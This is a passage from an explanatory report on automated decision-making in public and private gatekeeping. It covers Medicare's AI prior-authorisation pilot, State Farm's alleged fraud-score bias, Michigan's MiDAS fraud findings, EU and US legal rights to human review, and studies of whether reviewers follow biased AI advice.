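EFF obtained records about the pilot and has published them in batches. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) described about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) added more than 800 in October. According to EFF, two of the six companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, which covers Washington state, denied more requests than it approved.

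These are large numbers for services that about 207,500 people in all six states used in a year. One patient can account for several requests, though, and a request with a missing document can count as a denial even if the patient qualifies. The totals also don't show how many denials were correct. A high denial rate could mean that Virtix was too strict, that doctors hadn't learned the new paperwork, or that many of the treatments broke Medicare's rules.

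In Texas, where Cohere Health is the contractor, about 62% of requests got initial approval, and the figure rose to 84% after a physician's review. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* takes these figures from the Washington Post and warns that they cover a short period in one state. Approval rates in private Medicare plans often exceed 90%, but for a different mix of services.

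Of every 100 requests in Texas, 38 were not approved at first, and 22 of those were approved later. If a physician stepped in before the company sent its answer, the review worked as intended and approved more than half of the requests the software had not. If the physician stepped in only after a refusal, 22 patients in every 100 had to wait for an approval they should have had from the start.

Results from Ohio are even less informative about the AI. About a month before the launch, the state's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that the company would approve every request until it was. Even so, doctors there complained in March of waiting weeks for answers, and one described patients "calling our offices crying in pain". At least some of the harm therefore came from a rushed launch rather than overly strict software.

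CMS found similar problems elsewhere. In letters that Hanson describes, it told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and complained that Zyter, the Arizona company, had sent no letters. In March it questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems and said they hadn't affected its clinical reviews.

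### Delays in Washington and Oklahoma

Cantwell's report includes an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association. Procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks. The University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for an answer and had almost 100 patients waiting for steroid injections.

The hospitals have an interest in the outcome because the pilot adds to their work and can reduce their income, and Cantwell opposes the pilot. The survey also covers only the first few months and doesn't compare the hospitals with others outside the pilot. But CMS's own letters and status reports describe delays too, so the hospitals' account is believable even if the exact figures are uncertain. Healthcare Dive reports that CMS said it had no evidence of inappropriate denials at the time. Health secretary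 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Cantwell that excessive delays were unacceptable and promised to work with her office to fix them, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays*.

Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former postman with severe back pain, is one of the patients in Cantwell's report. His doctor recommended a steroid injection in February. Virtix refused it on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. While he waited, Edgerly couldn't drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but the provider wouldn't allow that while it was challenging the refusal. After the injection he could walk again. Virtix shouldn't earn anything from a denial it reversed so quickly, but that doesn't compensate Edgerly for the delay.

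Getting approval can also add travel and expense. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who has had regular spinal injections for several years. He drove two and a half hours to his clinic, learned that he needed approval, and had to return about a month later, so he spent ten hours on the road for one injection. He may go to Kansas, where the pilot doesn't apply, for future injections. A New Jersey doctor told Tahir that one of her patients had gone to hospital for more expensive care before the approval arrived. The pilot's payment formula doesn't subtract such costs, because it treats the average price of a refused treatment as money saved.

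### The repeal effort and the evaluation

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect. The finding allowed opponents to seek a repeal vote that a Senate minority couldn't block. Senator Ron Wyden introduced a resolution, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking it up.

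Some Republicans have also tried to stop the pilot. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have banned federal money for it. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that keeps the pilot running until at least 11 December, when the law expires. Opponents could try to add the ban to the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but a repeal would still need the president's signature.

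CMS can also expand the pilot. EFF found a June 2025 planning document that listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. These were only ideas, but a three-week wait would do far more damage in cancer care than in most of the services the pilot covers now.

CMS has not yet published an evaluation. In *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, Olsen (2026) reported in June that lawmakers were asking for more figures. EFF has since obtained the contracts for evaluating the pilot. CMS plans to track resubmissions, appeals, hospital stays and deaths, according to Federal Budget IQ. CMS chose the six states partly because it could compare them with others under the same regional contractors. That comparison could show whether spending fell and whether more patients were hospitalized.

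It would be less useful for estimating how many denials were wrong, since a wrong denial may leave someone in pain without sending her to hospital. That would require reviewing a random sample, as with nursing-facility denials. CMS already audits individual decisions to calculate the companies' quality scores, so it could extend those audits and publish the results for each company.

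## Fraud flags in insurance: State Farm and Michigan's unemployment system

An insurer that suspects fraud can delay a claim without refusing it, by asking for more documents, sending another inspector and taking longer to pay. Unlike a doctor who gets a refusal in the Medicare pilot, the customer may not know that a decision has been made. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in federal court in Chicago in December 2022, two Black homeowners say that software at State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States, subjects Black customers to these checks and delays more often than white customers. No court has decided whether they are right. Michigan's unemployment agency used software from 2013 to 2015 to find tens of thousands of people guilty of fraud, and it later reversed most of those findings.

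### How a fraud score slows a claim

Traditionally, an adjuster looks at the damage and decides what needs checking. Huskey and Wynn's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that State Farm now uses software for the first assessment, sorting claims into "no touch" or "low touch" claims, which the company pays almost at once, and "high touch" claims, which get more scrutiny. A claim can be classed as high touch because it is complicated or has a high fraud score. The homeowner may then have to find receipts, get a second repair estimate and wait for another inspection. If the insurer eventually pays, its records show an approved claim and no sign of a mistake.

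Extra checks cost an insurer little, so the threshold formula justifies ordering them on slight suspicion. If they cost $100 and a missed fraud costs $10,000, the threshold is about a 1% chance of fraud. If waiting for the checks would also cost an honest homeowner $1,500, perhaps because rain is coming through her roof, including that loss raises the threshold to about 14%.

The results of these checks can also make a biased system look accurate. Suppose two neighbourhoods each send in 1,000 claims, 20 of them fraudulent. The insurer investigates 30% of the claims from the first and 10% from the second, chosen at random, and catches every fraud it investigates. It will find about six frauds in the first and two in the second. A model trained on those records would predict three times as much fraud in the first. The complaint quotes a consumer group that warned regulators that fraud can't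 be found in claims that aren't investigated.

Sorting can also help customers, though. State Farm handles about 24,000 claims a day, and a customer with a simple claim gets her money sooner if nobody has to read it first. The industry is keen to use AI on simple claims, but many senior claims managers told Insurance Insider that they were wary of automated denials (*Will State Farm’s AI discrimination suit break the regulatory dam?*). So software may affect many more people by slowing their claims than by rejecting them.

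### Two damaged roofs

Hail damaged Jacqueline Huskey's roof in Matteson, Illinois, in June 2021. She says she heard nothing from State Farm for more than a month, and that the adjuster who then came wouldn't inspect the outside of the roof. Nearly four months after she made the claim, the company agreed to pay only for repairs inside the house. By then leaks had damaged her kitchen and two bathrooms. She estimates she had 20 to 30 conversations with the company.

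In March 2022 a storm tore the roof membrane off Riian Wynn's townhouse in Evanston and the three attached to it. Wynn and one of her neighbours, who is white, both had State Farm policies and filed claims on the same day. Wynn says the company asked her for documents, estimates and inspections that it didn't ask her neighbour for. Her claim took over eight months, about three months longer than her neighbour's, and at least 50 contacts with staff. State Farm also covered less of her repairs.

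The shared storm, insurer and date rule out many innocent explanations. But the damage inside the two homes may have differed, and the claims may have gone to adjusters who work at different speeds. State Farm also says, in the *Joint Initial Status Report* (2023) it filed with Huskey and Wynn, that it never screened either woman's claim for fraud. If so, a fraud score can't explain their delays, although software that sorts claims by complexity still might.

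### What the survey measured

To find out whether other customers had similar experiences, the plaintiffs rely on a 2021 YouGov survey of 799 State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states.

| Experience with a claim | White (648 people) | Black (151 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer paid within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Insurer asked for extra documents | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% |

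According to the complaint, chance alone would produce gaps this large less than 5% of the time for payment times, less than 1% for documents and less than 10% for contacts, so the result on documents is the strongest. With only 151 Black respondents, the true gap in documents could plausibly be from about 9 to 27 percentage points, even if YouGov's online respondents were a random sample of State Farm's customers. The figures on contacts are also unclear because the complaint compares "one-to-three" interactions with "three or more", and someone with exactly three could belong to either group.

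Even a real gap might come from differences in the claims themselves, rather than from race or software. Suppose State Farm pays 60% of simple claims and 10% of complicated ones within a month, regardless of the customer's race. If 58% of white customers' claims are simple but only 40% of Black customers' are, the company will pay 39% of the first group's claims and 30% of the second's within a month, matching the survey. Older houses or different weather could make one group's claims more complicated. The complaint doesn't say whether the survey accounted for such differences.

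The link to an algorithm is weaker still. YouGov asked people how State Farm had treated them, but they couldn't know whether software had flagged their claims. The plaintiffs argue that the software is the only plausible cause because every claim goes through it. But every claim that needs investigating also goes through a human adjuster, who could be the source of the bias. Comparing these results with the years before State Farm automated its claims would help separate the two possible causes. The complaint dates the current system to 2018 or earlier and includes no earlier figures.

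The proposed class is also broad. It would include any Black customer in the six states who had to send extra documents, had three or more contacts with staff or waited more than a month for payment. That describes 134 of the 151 Black respondents. At least 61% of the white respondents would meet the same test, since State Farm didn't pay them within a month. Much of what the lawsuit treats as a sign of suspicion seems to be normal when making a claim.

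### The 2023 ruling

The plaintiffs sued under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, claiming disparate impact. State Farm (2023) asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the survey's categories were arbitrary and that the plaintiffs hadn't said which algorithms they meant, how those algorithms were biased or whether they had affected either woman's claim.

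On 11 September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall let one legal claim continue under a section that bans discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. Kendall reasoned in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) that insurance is such a service because lenders require buyers to have it, and that it remains one after the buyer moves in. No binding precedent had applied the section to the handling of insurance claims, but none prevented a court from doing so.

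She dismissed the rest. State Farm hadn't made the plaintiffs' homes "unavailable", which would normally mean they had to move out. A binding appeals court ruling held that insurers don't provide "financial assistance" for housing. Huskey also couldn't seek an order changing State Farm's future conduct, because she was no longer a customer.

At this stage the plaintiffs needed only a plausible account of a disparity, a policy and a connection between them. Kendall accepted the survey on that basis and said State Farm could challenge its methods later. The company can also raise the McCarran-Ferguson Act again, which stops general federal laws from interfering with state insurance regulation. The Act could become a serious obstacle for the plaintiffs if the court has to judge whether State Farm's practices are actuarially sound, meaning justified by the risks it insures.

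State Farm denies discriminating. In Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag* (2025), a spokesman said the company was committed to paying what it owes "promptly and courteously".

### Looking for the algorithm

In February 2024, five months after the ruling, Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani wrote that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the software in question existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". His order is in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. He told the two sides to begin by identifying any tools that separate suspicious or complex claims from straightforward ones. State Farm had wanted to limit the search to machine learning and AI, but Harjani thought that might miss some of these tools. He deferred data on how the company treated its customers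 as a whole to a second phase.

This order of work spares State Farm an expensive search for documents about software it may not use. It also delays the most useful evidence, the claims data, which could show whether Black customers wait longer on similar claims, whatever the cause. In January 2025, while the first phase was still going on, another magistrate judge granted State Farm a protective order and denied most of the plaintiffs' request for more documents, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025).

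Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* reports that a judge refused to dismiss the case "in March", apparently March 2026. This is probably a mistaken date for the 2023 ruling. State Farm answered the complaint in October 2023, and the Clearinghouse's case history, which runs to February 2026, mentions no second request to dismiss and describes the exchange of evidence as continuing. In August 2026, Mealey's *Homeowners Defend Desire To Amend AI Insurance Review Case* reported that plaintiffs in a Chicago case, almost certainly this one, wanted to amend their complaint because the exchange of evidence had produced more data to support it.

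Scoles (2026) argues in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* that lawyers worry too much about getting evidence on algorithms once a housing case is under way, and that the harder part is finding enough evidence to start one. Huskey and Wynn's case supports the point about starting, since they needed a survey of 800 people. But more than a year after the ruling they were still arguing over what State Farm had to disclose, which suggests that lawyers have some reason to worry about the later stage too.

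### The regulators' audit tool

State regulators can ask an insurer about its software without a lawsuit. By August 2025, 24 states had adopted a bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the regulators' joint body, reminding insurers that existing laws apply to AI. In 2026 the NAIC began testing an AI Systems Evaluation Tool in 12 states. According to Bailey, the tool gives regulators a standard way to ask how an insurer manages its AI, including how it checks for bias and for models that become less accurate over time. They can then decide whether to investigate further. The NAIC expected to adopt a final version in November.

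The tool could reveal a problem before any customer suspects it, but only if regulators ask for results as well as policies, because an insurer can have a thorough written procedure to test for bias and still take longer to pay Black customers. Illinois, where Huskey and Wynn live, isn't one of the 12 states. Its regulator has had trouble getting even ordinary data from State Farm, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Sues to Force State Farm to Turn Over Homeowners* (2025), which accuses the company of refusing to comply with an examination of its home insurance business.

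### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared what people had said when they claimed benefits with what their employers had reported. It also searched claims going back as far as six years.

A mismatch could have many innocent causes. A worker might say she had been laid off while her employer recorded that she had quit. Wages could also seem not to match because claimants reported them weekly and employers quarterly. MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages evenly across all 13 weeks, so someone who worked the first few weeks and then lost her job seemed to have been earning money while she collected benefits.

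The agency then sent her a questionnaire asking whshe had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. One of the answers she could choose for the second question was that she needed the money. She had ten days to reply. Questionnaires often went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work, and letters sometimes went to old addresses. If the agency received no reply, the system issued a finding of fraud, in many cases without any employee looking at the file.

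An invented claimant shows how the steps fit together:

1. **The job ends.** Dana earns $650 a week for five weeks, loses her job and collects $350 a week in benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. She reports everything correctly.
2. **The records don't match.** Her employer reports $3,250 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that looks like $250 a week, including the eight weeks in which she reported no wages.
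3. **The question goes unseen.** A year later, the agency posts a questionnaire to her old online account. Dana has a new job and never logs in. Ten days pass.
4. **Silence becomes fraud.** The system finds that she misled the agency on purpose. The agency demands the $2,800 back and adds the standard penalty for larger sums, four times that amount. She now owes $14,000, plus interest.
5. **The appeal period ends.** She has 30 days to protest, but the notice is in the same account.
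6. **The agency collects.** It takes her tax refund and up to a quarter of her pay. This may be the first she hears of it.

Fraud requires intent to deceive, and nothing in this sequence is evidence of Dana's intent. The mismatch shows at most that two records differ. Her silence shows even less, because the agency cannot tell an honest person who never saw the question from a fraudster who ignored it. A human reviewer could have settled the matter by asking her employer which weeks she had worked.

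### The review and the compensation

The agency stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after claimants and their lawyers complained. It later reviewed its findings from the MiDAS period, partly because of a federal lawsuit that it settled in 2017.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share it reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

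Altogether the agency reversed about 44,000 of almost 63,000 findings, or 70%. The 93% that critics often quote comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 fully automatic cases. Both rates are much better evidence of error than the share of appeals that patients win against Medicare insurers, because the agency also reviewed the cases of people who had never objected. But the rates measure wrongful findings of fraud, and some of the people cleared may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

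By 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million. Compensation for the harm took longer. In September 2015 Grant Bauserman, whose tax refunds the agency had taken, sued on behalf of people in the same position. A lower court rejected the case as too late because the claimants hadn't acted within six months of the agency's notices. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six months began only when the agency took their property. The ruling mattered for people like Dana, who could otherwise have lost their right to sue before they knew they had been accused.

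In July 2022 the same court ruled, by four votes to three, that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. In October Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case. More than 3,000 people qualified for a share, an average of less than $6,700 each before lawyers' fees. The settlement covered only people whose money the agency had seized, so most of the 44,000 people whose findings it reversed got nothing from it.

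### Why extra scrutiny is harder to challenge

Michigan's claimants eventually had a written accusation with a sum and a date. Many saw it too late, but a lawyer could still use it to show what the agency had done, and the agency could find and review every similar case. State Farm's customers have no such document. A homeowner who waits four months may not be able to tell whether she is under suspicion or her adjuster has too many claims after a hailstorm, because the letters asking for receipts could look the same in both cases.

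A Black customer who waits a long time for payment can't tell from group figures whether biased software caused her delay, just as a rejected job applicant can't tell whether it caused the rejection. Even if biased software caused the survey's entire gap in payment times, it would account for only nine of every 70 long waits among Black customers. And if she gives up because she can't find a receipt, the insurer may close her claim without ever refusing it.

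A related case shows how much an insider's testimony helps. The owner of a property in Illinois accuses State Farm of presuming that claims from mostly Black zip codes are fraudulent. In August 2024 a judge refused to rule for the company without a trial, citing testimony from Carla Campbell-Jackson, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Loses Bid to End Insured’s Discrimination Claims* (2024). Complete records can also provide such evidence. Bloomberg Law describes research that found the Internal Revenue Service was three to five times more likely to audit Black taxpayers than others in some situations, such as when they claimed a tax credit for low earners. The agency confirmed the problem after its own review. One taxpayer could not have discovered the pattern from her own audit letter, which, like a request for more receipts, contains no accusation.

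Insurers have a fair reason not to warn people that they are under suspicion, since a fraudster could withdraw the claim and try again with better documents. That reason is weaker once the insurer has investigated and paid, so the insurer could then tell the customer that software had flagged her claim for extra checks and how many days these added. The insurer could also send a small random sample of flagged claims through the ordinary process and audit them after payment. Comparing how long these and the other flagged claims took would show how much delay the flag causes, and the audits would show what share of flagged customers are honest.

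## Legal rights to human review, and whether the review works

Someone who learns that software has turned her down may have a legal right to have a person review her case. In Europe, the broadest such right is Article 22 of the GDPR, the data protection law the Uber drivers relied on. American rules are narrower and often require notice or testing instead of human review. Human review is useful only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake and has the power to correct it, and experiments show that people often follow the software's decision.

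### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of online credit applications, and recruitment without any human intervention. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on their explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

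A gatekeeper might avoid the ban by having one company calculate the score and another formally make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions.

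The Court held that the score was itself a decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. According to the CJEU's summary, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

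The ruling could matter for European job applicants whose ratings come from a vendor. The rating probably counts as the decision if employers reject 98 of every 100 people the software rates "low", but probably not if they interview 40 of them. The Court set no percentage. It took the word "strongly" from the German court's description (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An applicant would therefore need evidence of how employers use the ratings, which only the employers and perhaps the vendor have.

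The SCHUFA ruling also leaves some doubt about a company that does its own scoring and has an employee approve the results, because it concerned two separate companies. The Amsterdam appeal court had already faced that situation in a case involving Uber, and it asked what the reviewers actually did. SCHUFA supports the same approach.

### What the company has to explain

In 2025 the Court explained what a person can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to Recent Developments in European Consumer Law's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

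Under the ruling, summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, she might learn that the company would have approved her with three years of payment history instead of one. If she has paid her bills for five years, she then knows some of her records are missing.

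This kind of explanation helps most when the data are wrong. If she really has only one year of history, the explanation doesn't show whether people like her more often fail to pay, so she still can't tell whether the rule is good.

SCHUFA and Uber had both cited trade secrets to justify withholding information. Since the 2025 ruling, a company that wants to do so must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure. The customer may still have to go to court before the company hands over the material.

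In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed this. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had yet to agree its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing Article 22 applies until the Parliament and the Council adopt a final text.

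### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and software that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance. The insurance category doesn't cover sorting home insurance claims, so a European customer in Huskey's position would get little help from it.

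Developers must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits and override them. Employers and insurers that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell those affected that such a system is in use. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even when the decision isn't solely automated, so it would close the gap that Metikoš criticised in the Uber ruling.

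Most of this was due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed it through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on the 27th, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the category that includes hiring and insurance in its *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The duty to tell people about the system also has a new date, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, people probably can't rely on it before December 2027 either.

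The same law made it easier to use personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. That could help a company find out whether its software disadvantages a group whose members it can't otherwise identify. For now, most job applicants must rely on the GDPR and ordinary discrimination law, while platform workers have more specific rights under the Platform Work Directive, as do social media users under the Digital Services Act.

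### American rules on notice, testing and review

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The main state and city rules differ in what they give a person who has been turned down:

| Rule | Applies to | What the person can get | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Hiring tools that dominate or replace human judgement | Notice and published bias results | Enforced since July 2023 |
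| California's civil rights rules | Automated systems in employment | A discrimination claim, with records kept for four years | October 2025 |
| Illinois's human rights amendments | AI in employment decisions | Notice and a discrimination claim | January 2026 |
| California's privacy rules | Tools that largely replace a human in important decisions | Notice, information and often an opt-out or appeal | January 2027 |
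| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Tools that "materially influence" important decisions | Notice and human review | January 2027 |

New York's law has the longest record. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The employer must have an independent auditor compare results by sex, race and ethnicity every year, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it wouldn't have helped with Mobley's claims on those grounds. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the city's rules don't require employers to provide one.

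Researchers from Cornell University and other organisations checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. An employer that published no audit may therefore be breaking the law, or may not have used a tool the law covers.

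The city relied on complaints to find out which, and that also failed. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that 75% of test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency. The agency had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they don't deter violations that the agency doesn't notice. The agency has promised better training and complaint handling. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

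Illinois and California instead apply discrimination law to automated employment tools. Illinois bans discriminatory uses of AI and requires notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). California also requires employers to keep data from automated systems for four years. That data could be used to compare outcomes between groups, which a single applicant cannot do from her own case. Neither state's employment rule gives a rejected applicant a general right to have a person reconsider her application.

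California's privacy regulations come closer to that. From January 2027, a large business that uses software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care must generally either let people opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An employer needs to do neither if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job and the software works without unlawful discrimination. That exemption could cover most résumé screening, and an applicant can't easily check whether the software meets the condition.

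### Colorado's retreat and the federal pressure on states

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It covers areas including employment, insurance and health care (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026). The new law keeps duties on notice, records and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*), but drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement to assess a system's impact.

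The 2024 law would have required companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The new law leaves it to rejected applicants to ask for a review, and a reviewer who sees only one file can't tell whether the software passes fewer women than men. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but applicants who rely on it will face the same problems of proof as Mobley.

Supporters of the new law can argue that it applies more widely because it covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, so an employer can't escape it simply by having a person click "reject". How widely it applies will depend partly on the courts. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned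 in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay the law's start.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the retreat with wider worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a spending bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a federal lawsuit gives legislators a reason to write weaker laws.

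### Cigna's doctors and the laws on medical denials

A rule that a human must decide may achieve little, as an example from health insurance shows. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American insurer Cigna. The software compared each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered a test or procedure acceptable, and passed claims that didn't match to a doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

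At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for the two months. A former Cigna doctor said the doctors approved denials in batches without opening patients' files. When Cigna considered adding one nerve test to the list, it estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

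Cigna replied that PxDx was simple code-matching, not AI, that it helped pay doctors faster, and that it applied to routine, inexpensive procedures that patients had already received. A denial therefore didn't stop anyone from getting those treatments, but some patients had to pay the bill. The speed of the reviews shows that the reviewing doctors weren't assessing individual patients' medical needs. It doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because a correct denial might take very little time if the policy excludes a test for a given diagnosis.

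Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their class action continue. As in the UnitedHealth case, the dispute was partly about documents that promised members a decision by a medical director.

A law California passed in 2024 allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician to deny care on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors were licensed too, so the law's requirement that an insurer's software consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances may be more important. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement. Neither law sets a minimum review time, and enforcing them will probably require records of who opened which file and for how long.

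State insurance laws like these generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage or the plans that large employers fund themselves. In February 2024, federal officials told Medicare Advantage insurers that they may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end the patient's coverage based on that prediction alone.

### Whether people correct the software or copy it

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what happens when people get biased advice. They analyzed results from 528 participants in the United States, who chose candidates for 16 kinds of job. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview from five invented résumés of men. Four of the résumés were from equally qualified candidates, two White and two Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the fifth was from someone plainly unsuitable.

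The first round had no AI advice. In the others, a simulated AI recommended candidates evenly, moderately favoured one group or recommended both members of one group and neither of the other. Because participants chose three people, anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to give one group two places and the other group one. These are the results for the better-paid jobs:

| AI advice | Participants who gave White men two places |
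|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favours White men | 75% |
| Strongly favours White men | 90% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% |
| Strongly favours the other group | 9% |

If participants show no preference, each of the four candidates has about a 75% chance of an interview. When 90% of participants give White men two places, each White candidate's chance rises to 95% and each of the others' falls to 55%. Even the moderate bias produces rates of about 88% and 63%. The lower rate is 71% of the higher, which fails the four-fifths rule.

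Participants with hiring experience were no more resistant to the advice, and in some rounds even people who called it poor or unimportant shifted their choices towards it. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations first seemed to make participants choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

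The study doesn't show that people would follow the AI in rejecting a clearly better candidate. All four suitable candidates were about equally good, so participants could save time by following the advice without having to choose a worse one. They were also paid online participants who would never meet the people they chose. But real recruiters often have many similar applicants and little time, and if they use biased advice to choose between them, they can exclude a lot of people without anyone making an obvious mistake. The researchers also discarded 429 rounds because an error had given some participants the wrong mix of recommendations, which left 1,526 rounds.

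People do sometimes catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong score. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had the caller's account and official records, which gave them reason to doubt a score that didn't fit. Wilson and colleagues' participants had no such evidence, because nothing in the résumés contradicted the recommendations.

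### What a reviewer needs

For a review to be useful, the reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, enough time to read the file, and information that the software didn't have. If she needs a manager's permission to reverse a rejection but not to confirm it, she will confirm more rejections. If she sees only a fraud score and the data behind it, she will usually reach the same conclusion as the software. The Uber driver who got an interview was able to give the company new information.

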